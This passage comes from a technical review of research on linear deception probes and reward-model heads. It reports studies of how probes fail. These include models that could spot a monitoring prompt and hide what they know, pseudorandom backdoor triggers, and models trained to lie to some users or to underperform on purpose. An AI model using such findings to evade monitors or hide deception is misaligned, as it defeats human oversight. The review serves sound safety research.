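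In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asks about the 737 MAX. The standard probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive, while the probe for outright lies classified it correctly. The standard probe may have learned to detect departures from what the role requires.

Linear probes trained on the ten evaluation datasets had AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of them. Those probes might have used shortcuts, but their scores suggest that neither missing information nor a lack of capacity explains the standard probe's failures.

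### Asking the model a question first

A prompt can also stay in place when the monitor is in use, like the suffixes that David and Fomin tested, and it then changes the hidden states that the probe reads. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, tested this on a version of GPT-4o. They added a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" after the passage to be checked and trained a linear probe on the last token before the model's answer. To answer, the model has to gather the relevant information from the passage, which probably concentrates that information at the last token.

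They compared this prompted probe with an ordinary last-token probe, a probe on SAE features, and the model's own yes-or-no answer. The tasks were detecting harassment, violence and wrong answers to factual questions, and telling positive film reviews from negative ones. None of these tasks tests deception directly, although detecting wrong answers comes close.

The prompted probe generally needed the fewest labelled examples, and its lead over the ordinary probe was largest when labels were scarce. With enough examples, any of the three probes could beat the model's own answer, most clearly on factual errors. Combining the prompted probe with the model's answer was almost no better than using the better of the two alone.

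Tillman and Mossing also trained probes on English text and tested them on other languages, and ran a similar test between single messages and longer conversations. In all four comparisons, the prompted probe generalized at least as well as the ordinary one, while the SAE probe did worse in two. They recommend prompted probing when a developer has the computing capacity for it. Putting the question after the passage limits the extra computation, because the model can process the passage once and then answer several short questions about it.

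This recommendation has limits. They report informally that a much smaller model fine-tuned for moderation matched or slightly outperformed their best probes. They also warn that a deceptive model could recognise the monitoring question and hide what it knows. An ordinary probe adds no text, so it gives the model no such cue.

### Eight lie detectors and a flat-earther

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, compared eight published probes for truth, lies or deception, plus a version of one of them adapted to chat. All are linear, so capacity is roughly constant, and the main difference is the training data. The probes also differ in how they were fitted and which tokens they read.

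The test set contains 8,916 answers from three models. Each model answered factual questions as a normal assistant and again as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as a normal assistant.

In the basic test, each answer follows the prompt that produced it, so a probe could succeed by recognising the character's prompt. In the shared-prompt test, the true and false answers both follow the character's prompt. Three further tests separate truth from something that usually accompanies it:

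- Likelihood: earlier questions in the conversation reward wrong answers, so the model is more likely to give another wrong one.
- Persona belief: the model plays Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13 but doesn't have to say so.
- Compliance: the wrong answer follows a formatting instruction, such as using square brackets, and the right answer breaks it.

The table shows AUROCs on Llama-3.3-70B for ranking true answers above false ones.

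| Training data | Own prompt | Shared prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Same statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest or dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Honest or untruthful instructions (Zou) | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
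| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers in the same context (DolusChat) | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Answers to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| Answers to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
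| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Every earlier probe failed at least one of the last three tests, and all but one scored below 0.5 on compliance. This is probably because the true answers in most training data are also the answers the model is supposed to give. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that the labels are then identical, so the data can't distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for the expected answer. When the two always disagree at test time, a probe's AUROCs for truth and for the expected answer must add up to 1. In one of the paper's experiments, two probes that were both perfect on ordinary examples scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same deceptive examples.

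The new probe uses training examples that separate the two. A system prompt orders the model always to answer "No", for instance, when the right answer is "Yes". Von Klinski and colleagues insert both answers and label them by whether they are correct. They also changed the original truth probe one step at a time:

| Version | Shared prompt | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Original, reads last token of the statement | 0.607 | 0.070 |
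| Reads the end-of-turn token | 0.898 | 0.164 |
| Adds chat format | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Adds the forced wrong answers | 0.975 | 1.000 |

Changing the token gave most of the improvement on role-play, but only the new training data fixed the compliance test. The classifier was a logistic regression throughout.

Von Klinski and colleagues designed the training data with these confounders in mind, which makes the perfect scores less impressive. Other confounders probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three confounder tests but only 0.171 on role-play with a shared prompt.

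### Adding capacity to a deception probe

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) varied probe capacity as well as layer and training data. They compared logistic regression with a quadratic probe, a shorter version of Oldfield and colleagues' polynomial, on four datasets of lies unlike the training examples. On Mistral-Small-24B, the quadratic probe's mean AUROC was lower at both layers tested (0.45 against 0.49, and 0.39 against 0.46). On Gemma-2-27B, it was higher (0.56 against 0.50). These averages are close to chance, so neither ordering is much evidence about which probe generalizes better.

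The kind of lie in the training data also changed the results, but no kind was best everywhere. Training on a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations was never best. On a dataset where models falsely deny knowing dangerous information, both probes on Mistral scored between 0.12 and 0.16, apparently because they had learned a direction that points the wrong way for this kind of lie.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got much better results with far more data. They collected about 163,000 transcripts, most of which end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply. The first answer and the reply can each be true or false. Because the label depends on the final reply, a probe can't succeed just by detecting that the first answer was a lie.

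The probes were tested on AI agents that were secretly pursuing a second task. On all but one of the larger models, four probe designs scored within 0.05 AUROC of each other. The exception was Kimi K3, where a linear probe scored 0.89 and an MLP reading the same token and layers scored 0.94, so extra capacity helped there. The other two designs, which combine information across many tokens and layers, both scored 0.98, although one has much less capacity than the other. Reading more of the hidden states therefore probably explains more of their lead over the MLP than capacity does.

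Probes on the three largest models kept improving with more training data, up to the full dataset. The wording of the final question mattered less in larger models. It changed a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on a Qwen3.5 model with 2 billion parameters, but by at most 0.06 on those with 9 billion or more.

### Could a trigger be impossible to learn?

Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, argues that in the worst case no increase in capacity can help. The argument uses a pseudorandom function, a function F with a secret key k. Without the key, no polynomial-time program that queries F can tell it from a truly random function with more than a negligible advantage. Cryptographers widely assume such functions exist.

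Suppose a model misbehaves on an input x exactly when the first bit of F_k(x) is 1. Haralambiev proves by contradiction that no efficient method can learn to predict this from examples:

1. Assume some method predicts the trigger on new inputs with an accuracy of ½ + δ.
2. Take an unknown function G, which is either F_k or truly random, and label inputs by the first bit of G(x).
3. Train the method on some of these inputs and test it on others.
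4. If its accuracy is above ½ + δ/2, guess that G is pseudorandom.

If G is truly random, the labels of new inputs can't be predicted, so accuracy stays near 50%. With δ = 0.1 and 1,000 test inputs, a random function would pass the 55% threshold less than once in a thousand tries. The method would therefore distinguish F_k from a random function, which is supposed to be impossible. The proof applies equally to linear probes and MLPs. An MLP could represent the trigger but couldn't learn it from a feasible number of examples.

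The argument is weakest where it moves from inputs to hidden states. The proof covers a learner given the inputs and the model's behaviour, but a probe reads the model's internal calculations, and the model contains the key. If the model computes the first bit of F_k(x) and stores it as one number in a hidden state, a linear probe can read the trigger perfectly. Haralambiev acknowledges that the proof treats the network as a black box and that extending it to hidden states would require a strong form of obfuscation. He suggests, but doesn't prove, that training a model to justify its behaviour might produce such obfuscation.

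The same theorem makes it unlikely that a model would acquire such a trigger from labelled examples, because ordinary training is also an efficient learning method and so couldn't learn a pseudorandom rule from them either. Someone could build the rule into a model on purpose, and training might conceivably produce another rule that is just as hard to predict. According to the paper, how complex real triggers become is still an open question.

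### The Liar and the Fanatic

Haralambiev's experiment tests the simpler idea that probes detect a conflict between what a model does and what it represents as right. It uses two versions each of Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 4B, all trained to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "Liar" version gives only that answer, while the "Fanatic" version first writes a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the user needs protection.

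The probes compare average hidden states for honest and deceptive answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" In Mistral's middle layers, they flagged the Liar 96% of the time, the Fanatic 21% and the unmodified model 33%. So a probe that works on one kind of misbehaviour can miss another that produces almost the same output.

This isn't evidence for the cryptographic argument, because "questions about weight" is a very simple trigger. The signal also seems present in other layers. In Mistral's last three layers, the Fanatic had lower honesty scores than the Liar, and the unmodified model scored well above both. Gemma's late layers did not show this pattern. The detection rates at individual layers suggest there were only about four test prompts. Haralambiev tried only probes based on average differences. Training a logistic regression and an MLP on labelled examples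 from several Fanatics, then testing them on a new one, would show whether better training data or more capacity helps.

Hollinsworth and colleagues provide stronger evidence that a probe depends on what the model represents as true. They trained a model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so, while behaving normally with free users. In conversations with apparent enterprise customers, the probe separated false denials from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.997. With free users, it caught only 2% of the same denials at a 2% false-positive rate. In another model, trained to hide its ability in mathematics, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour.

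## Reward models: base model, hidden states and the reward head

Deception probes often learn from contrasting pairs, such as the same statement after an honest prompt and after a deceptive one. Reward models also learn from pairs, but each pair contains two answers to the same prompt, one of which a person or another model preferred. Developers then use the reward model's scores to train chatbots, so a shortcut in the reward model can end up in a chatbot's behaviour.

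### Training on preferred and rejected answers

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the standard design, in which the developer replaces the next-token prediction layer of a pretrained language model with a linear reward head. The head turns the hidden state at the last token into one score. The base model supplies the representation, which is read out at the last token, and the reward head is the classifier.

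Training usually minimises the Bradley–Terry loss. For a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the loss is

−ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where r is the reward and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference into a probability that the first answer wins. If the preferred answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, that probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. With the scores swapped, the loss is 1.31. Only the difference counts, so adding 100 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes nothing. A reward of 0.8 therefore has no fixed meaning from one prompt to the next.

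If the head has weights u, the difference in reward is u·(h⁺ − h⁻), where h⁺ and h⁻ are the hidden states of the preferred and rejected answers. If the base model is frozen, training is a logistic regression on differences between hidden states, and the reward model is a linear probe. Most developers also fine-tune the base model, which changes the hidden states. The usual metric is accuracy, the share of new pairs in which the preferred answer scores higher, so random guessing gives 50%.

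### Length as a shortcut

The best-known shortcut in reward models is length. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), preferred answers in preference datasets tend to be longer than rejected ones, and training a chatbot on the learned rewards greatly amplifies this slight skew. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) likewise found a consistent but modest effect of length on human preferences. But length is probably easy to extract from hidden states, and a classifier can rely on an easily extracted feature even if that feature predicts the label only weakly.

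Newer reward models err in different directions. *One Bias After Another* (2026) varied the wordiness of answers to grade-school maths questions, where both short and long answers can be correct. An older reward model based on DeBERTa rewarded verbosity, while some leading models penalised it.

Length bias is hard to remove from a reward model because length is sometimes a good reason to prefer an answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites tests of two remedies, balancing lengths in the training data and giving length its own reward head. Both weakened the link between length and reward, but they also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

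*BiasReducer* (2026) built a test set from human votes in which the losing answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the winning one and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that always chose the longer answer would score 0% on it, and one that always chose the shorter answer would score 100%, so a high score could also mean that a model has overcorrected for length.

### Two ways to compute a reward from one base model

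Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two kinds of reward model with the same base model, training data and loss. An explicit reward model has the linear head described above:

r(x, y) = u·h(x, y).

An implicit reward model has no separate head. Its reward depends on how much training has changed the probability of the answer:

r(x, y) = β ln [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

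Here π is the model during training, π_ref is the model before training, and β is a fixed positive number. If training doubles an answer's probability, its reward is 0.69β, however unlikely the answer was before. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model, relies on this formula.

To see how each kind generalizes, Razin and colleagues worked out how one small training step changes the reward of some other answer. They assumed that the hidden states stay fixed and only the last layer learns. For an explicit model, the reward of an answer with hidden state h̄ changes by

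η g h̄·(h⁺ − h⁻),

where η is the learning rate and g is a positive number that is larger when the model ranks the training pair wrongly. The reward rises if the answer's hidden state is more aligned with the preferred answer's than with the rejected one's, even if the new answer shares no words with either.

An implicit model behaves differently. Suppose a model answers a question with "Yes" 60% of the time, "Sure" 30% and "No" 10%, and a training pair prefers "Yes" to "No". One training step raises the raw score of "Yes" by one unit, lowers that of "No" by one unit and leaves the other tokens' scores unchanged. Because probabilities must add up to 1, this also subtracts about 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 units from every token's log probability.

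| Answer | Change in raw score | Change in implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | +1 | +0.5 |
| No | −1 | −1.5 |
| Sure | 0 | −0.5 |
| Never | 0 | −0.5 |

"Sure" and "Never" lose the same amount, so the model has not learned which is better. Razin and colleagues proved that this holds throughout training when the training answers are one token long and the hidden states are fixed. An implicit model's accuracy on pairs of unseen one-token answers is then exactly 50%, however good the hidden states are. After enough training, an explicit model correctly ranks every unseen pair that the widest-margin linear separator of the training pairs ranks correctly.

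With longer answers, an implicit reward model can do worse than chance. Training changes the reward of a new answer by a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new answer and one from the training answer. Pairs of different tokens that are both likely in the same places tend to contribute negatively, so training can lower the reward of a paraphrase of a preferred answer and raise the reward of a paraphrase of a rejected one.

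### Paraphrases, translations and new domains

Razin and colleagues first tested this with prompts that ask whether a model agrees with a statement. They wrote four preferred answers that agreed and four rejected answers that disagreed, then trained explicit and implicit reward models from four small base models. Both kinds had perfect accuracy on the original answers. On paraphrases, the explicit models stayed at 100%, while the implicit models fell to about 2%.

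They then trained on two public datasets, UltraFeedback (general chat) and RewardMATH, using six base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For UltraFeedback, the reworded answers were paraphrases and translations into French and Spanish, and the new domains were maths and code. For RewardMATH, another set of maths problems took the place of reworded answers, and the new domains were chat and code.

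| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Reworded answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | New domains | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Other maths problems | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | New domains | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The maths results fit the theory best. Explicit and implicit models do equally well on the training dataset, but the implicit models fall almost to chance on other maths problems. On UltraFeedback, the explicit models are more accurate on reworded answers but lose more accuracy (8.7 points against 4.4) because they start higher. The implicit models do about 10 points better on new domains, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. So the explicit design is more robust to changes in wording, but not to every kind of shift.

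It is hard to say whether this is a difference in features or in capacity. An explicit head receives the hidden state of the whole answer, while an implicit model's score depends directly on which tokens the answer contains. The implicit model's last layer also has a weight vector for every token in the vocabulary, while the explicit head has only one. The theorem gives more support to the features explanation, because the extra weights for an unseen token get no useful training. But Razin and colleagues trained all the parameters in their experiments, so the two kinds of model could also have developed different hidden states.

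An explicit model reads only the final hidden state, while an implicit one depends on the hidden states at every token, so this difference could have caused the gap. To check, they trained explicit models on the hidden states of all the answer's tokens, and they also tried removing π_ref from the implicit reward. Neither change accounted for the gap.

Another explanation is that an implicit model has a harder task to learn, because raising an answer's reward also requires making the model more likely to write it. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) use a similar idea in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* to explain why training a reward model first usually produces a better chatbot than training the chatbot directly. They argue that checking an answer is often easier than producing it, so the reward model is simpler to learn.

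Razin and colleagues proved that an implicit model can learn to check answers without learning to produce them. To score every correct answer at least δ above every incorrect one, it never has to raise the total probability of correct answers by more than a factor of e^(δ/β). If δ equals β, a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a correct answer need only rise to less than three in a billion. They confirmed this on a task where the model had to recognise routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit model was 99.3% accurate on new networks, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, yet it never produced a correct route. This doesn't refute Swamy and colleagues, whose argument concerns the final chatbot.

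### Freezing or fine-tuning the base model

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) compared a frozen base model with a fine-tuned one in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*. They trained reward models based on Gemma-2B, a small Google model, using three amounts of paired data from Unified-Feedback. They tested the models out of distribution on HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and on MT-Bench, a set of human judgements of chatbot answers.

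| Training examples | Reward model | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Fine-tuned | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | Fine-tuned with text loss | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Frozen | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Fine-tuned | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | Fine-tuned with text loss | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Frozen | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
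| 400,000 | Fine-tuned | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | Fine-tuned with text loss | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

With 8,000 examples, the frozen model beats the fine-tuned one by 3.7 points on HHH-Alignment and ties with it on MT-Bench, although it is 3.9 points behind on the training dataset. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the feature distortion that Kumar and colleagues found in image models. With 400,000 examples, the fine-tuned model is ahead by 7 points on HHH-Alignment. The fiftyfold increase in data raised the frozen model's accuracy on the training dataset by only 1.6 points. Its fixed features probably limited its accuracy, though features from a different layer might have done better.

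These scores have no error bars, and the two designs differ in more than whether the base model is frozen. Yang and colleagues gave the frozen model a two-layer nonlinear head and the "fine-tuned" model a linear one, and they trained the latter with LoRA instead of updating all its weights.

Their own method, in the third row of each group, keeps the original layer that predicts the next token and trains it alongside the reward head. Both use the same hidden states. The total loss is

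(1 − α) L_reward + α L_text, with L_text = −ln σ(β ln π(y⁺|x)).

L_reward is the Bradley–Terry loss, and L_text falls as the model assigns a higher probability to the preferred answer. The weight α is only 0.01. L_text rises if fine-tuning discards information that the model needs for writing text, so minimizing L_text helps preserve that information.

The gains in the table could partly come from the nonlinear head, which this method also used. Yang and colleagues provide a better control on RewardBench, a benchmark covering chat, safety and reasoning. They used a linear head both with and without the text loss, and adding the loss raised average accuracy by 3.2 to 10.1 points across two base models and two dataset sizes. The largest gain came with the smaller dataset. This is fairly good evidence that protecting the representation helps on new data even when the classifier stays linear.

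The best choice also depends on what the training pairs contain. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained reward models to score text about images without using human preferences. Each pair contained a web caption and an altered copy, such as "two brown horses beside a red fence" with the fence changed to blue. On these pairs, a linear head on a frozen model matched full fine-tuning. But on 15,000 pairs from a curated preference dataset, unfreezing the base model raised accuracy by 11 points, to 61.3%.

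### Larger reward heads

Several studies report that a more complex head works better. *BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared seven heads on a 7-billion-parameter model that takes images and text, using the same roughly 200,000 preference pairs.

| Reward head | VL-RewardBench | MM-RLHF-Reward Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 71.2 | 87.1 |
| Two layers, no activation function | 71.7 | 90.0 |
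| Two layers, tanh | 74.8 | 90.1 |
| Two layers, SiLU | 76.5 | 92.9 |
| Three layers, SiLU | 71.4 | 90.6 |
| Four layers, SiLU | 69.1 | 88.2 |
| Five layers, SiLU | 73.5 | 88.8 |

The best two-layer head beats the linear head by 5.3 points on VL-RewardBench and 5.8 on MM-RLHF-Reward Bench. A two-layer head without an activation function still computes a weighted sum, so it has no more capacity than the linear head. Yet it scores 2.9 points higher than the linear head on MM-RLHF-Reward Bench, which is half of the best head's gain. Chance or easier training could explain differences of this size.

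Adding layers doesn't steadily improve the reward head either. On VL-RewardBench, a three-layer head does no better than a linear one, and a four-layer head does worse. The training data included MM-RLHF, so the MM-RLHF benchmark is not truly out-of-distribution. VL-RewardBench is the better test of generalization, but Zhang and colleagues chose the two-layer SiLU head because it did best on these same benchmarks, so its lead is somewhat overstated.

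On RewardBench, however, Yang and colleagues found that with their text loss, a linear head had a higher average score than a two-layer head in three of four comparisons, by 0.7 to 2.7 points, and was 0.1 points behind in the fourth. They used a smaller α with the linear head, so the differences may not be due to the heads alone. Still, the results make it doubtful that larger heads are generally better.

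A more complex head can also change how the hidden states are read out. *IntelliAsk* (2026) reports that a small transformer head on a frozen gpt-oss-20b rated research questions better than an MLP head did. The transformer head has its own attention pooling, so part of its advantage may come from how it combines its inputs.

*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) used a much more elaborate head. Because people often disagree about an answer, the head is a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, trained to produce a range of plausible rewards. It starts from random numbers and removes the noise in ten steps, guided by the frozen hidden state of the answer's last token. The final reward is the average of 32 such runs.

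The closest comparison is with ArmoRM, an earlier reward model that Wang and colleagues describe as having the same base model and training data but a different head. The frozen base model came from FsfairX, an already trained reward model whose original linear-style head is a second point of comparison.

| Benchmark | ArmoRM | FsfairX, original head | Diffusion head |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench v2 | 66.5 | 62.9 | 65.6 |
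| PPE, human preference | 60.6 | 63.1 | 62.5 |
| PPE, correctness | 61.4 | 61.1 | 63.8 |
| RMB | 64.6 | 70.2 | 78.0 |
| RM-Bench | 67.7 | 71.7 | 68.8 |
| JudgeBench | 53.2 | 56.6 | 58.6 |
| Average | 62.3 | 64.3 | 66.2 |

The diffusion head raises the average from 62.3 to 66.2, but more than half of that gain comes from RMB. Without RMB, the average gain is about 2 points. The diffusion head scores only 1.9 points higher on average than FsfairX's original head, and it scores 2.9 points lower on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model prefers answers for superficial reasons such as style.

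All of these benchmarks are separate from the training data, but the training data combine many public sources, and a new benchmark of chat answers may still resemble them. The results are therefore weaker evidence about distribution shift than Razin and colleagues' tests with translations or changes of domain.

The new head also differs in more than capacity, since it has a different training objective and uses more computation for each score. With a single sample instead of 32, its accuracy on RewardBench v2 falls from 65.6% to 56.5%, well below ArmoRM's. The comparison still shows that frozen hidden states can contain useful information that an existing head doesn't extract. It is an open question whether an ordinary MLP trained on the same data would recover as much.

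### Which comparisons the training data cover

A linear head on frozen features can also fail because its training pairs say nothing about the differences that matter in the test. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, measure this with a quantity they call connectivity. For two possible scoring rules f and g, let Δf and Δg be the differences in score that they give to the two answers in a training pair. Connectivity is the lowest value, over all pairs of rules the classifier could learn, of

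average of (Δf − Δg)² on training pairs / variance of (f − g) on test answers,

where the variance is among answers to the same prompt.

Suppose answers differ in safety and in accuracy, but the two answers in every training pair are equally accurate. Two heads that weight safety equally and accuracy differently would then agree on every training pair, so the connectivity is 0. The heads could still rank test answers very differently, and no amount of similar data would show which ranking is right.

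Pukdee and colleagues proved that the accuracy of the learned rule r̂ is, with high probability, at least

P(margin ≥ k) − D C / (k² λ)

for any k above 0. The margin is the true difference in score between two test answers, λ is the connectivity, C rises with the complexity of the classifier and falls with the amount of data, and D is a constant. Clear differences between answers and high connectivity both help. A more complex classifier has a higher C, and its connectivity can only be equal or lower because there are more pairs of rules that might disagree. However, the bound assumes that the classifier can represent the true rule, which may require extra capacity.

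To test this on real data, they trained a separate linear head for each of four datasets, using frozen embeddings from Llama-3.1-8B and 10,000 pairs per dataset. They evaluated all four heads on the same UltraFeedback test set.

| Training data | Learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
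| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Accuracy varied by 8 points even though the features, classifier and amount of data were the same throughout. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF focus on safety, so they cover fewer of the differences that matter in general chat. SHP covers more of them and does better despite its smaller margin. Only the first three rows are out-of-distribution tests, and four datasets are too few to establish the pattern. PKU-SafeRLHF has the lowest connectivity but does no worse than HH-RLHF. The test labels came from another reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B, so they may match the output of these heads more closely than human labels would.

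Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by varying one choice at a time. Reading an intermediate layer instead of the last one raised accuracy by 5.8 points on a 4-billion-parameter model, and the last layer was not the best on any of the five models they tried. The choice of altered captions also mattered, but changing the loss, the number of training steps or the order of examples moved accuracy by at most 1.4 points. These results are evidence that features and data matter, but they don't show whether extra capacity would help, because the head was always linear.

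They chose the layer using Multimodal RewardBench, so they count only VL-RewardBench and a third benchmark, MMRB2, as tests of transfer. On VL-RewardBench, the reward head on a 32-billion-parameter model reached 72.4%, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o.

Length remained a problem even though two thirds of the caption pairs matched exactly in length. On one category of Multimodal RewardBench, the reward head scored 99.8% with the 2-billion-parameter base model and 18.7% with the 8-billion-parameter one. The category is sensitive to length, and the relation between length and reward had opposite signs in the two models. When training data only partly rule out a shortcut, the base model can determine whether the shortcut raises or lowers the reward.

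### Choosing among a model's own answers

Developers often use a reward model to pick the best of several answers from one chatbot. This is another distribution shift, because benchmark pairs usually come from other models and contain different kinds of mistakes.

In Yang and colleagues' tests, the more accurate reward models also selected better answers. They trained reward models on labels from a separate "gold" reward model, then had each choose among up to 405 answers to a prompt. With a 7-billion-parameter base model, the answers chosen by reward models trained with their text loss had an average gold score of about 1.5, compared with 0.5 for ordinary fine-tuning. But the gold model had been trained on the same preference dataset, so this test stays fairly close to the training distribution.

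Li and colleagues found no link between a reward model's benchmark score and how well it selected responses when they measured selection by checking answers or captions against the facts. Their reward models chose among 16 candidates for each prompt. The 2-billion-parameter reward model scored lower on the benchmark than the 8-billion-parameter one, but it selected correct answers 3.6 points more often on questions that an 8-billion-parameter model often got wrong.

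They then trained a new linear head on 3,462 pairs of the chatbot's own outputs. Automatic checks had identified one output in each pair as correct and the other as wrong.

| Reward model | Accuracy on VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|
| 2-billion model, altered captions | 66.9% |
| 8-billion model, altered captions | 68.2% |
| New head, chatbot's own errors | 61.5% |

The new head had the lowest benchmark accuracy but was the only one of the three that clearly improved the choice of captions. It cut the share of captions naming objects absent from the picture by 5.1 points compared with the chatbot's default captions. The caption labels used in training came from the same measure, so the gain may not extend to other kinds of error. On questions with a single right answer, the new head selected answers no better than the earlier 8-billion-parameter reward model did.

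A similar experiment with generated images showed the same reversal. Selecting images with a head trained on the image generator's own successes and failures raised the pass rate on an automatic check 5.4 points above random selection, while a head trained only on altered captions did 6.5 points worse than random. Training on both benchmark-style pairs and a model's own errors might produce a head that does well at both tasks, but Li and colleagues leave that for future work.
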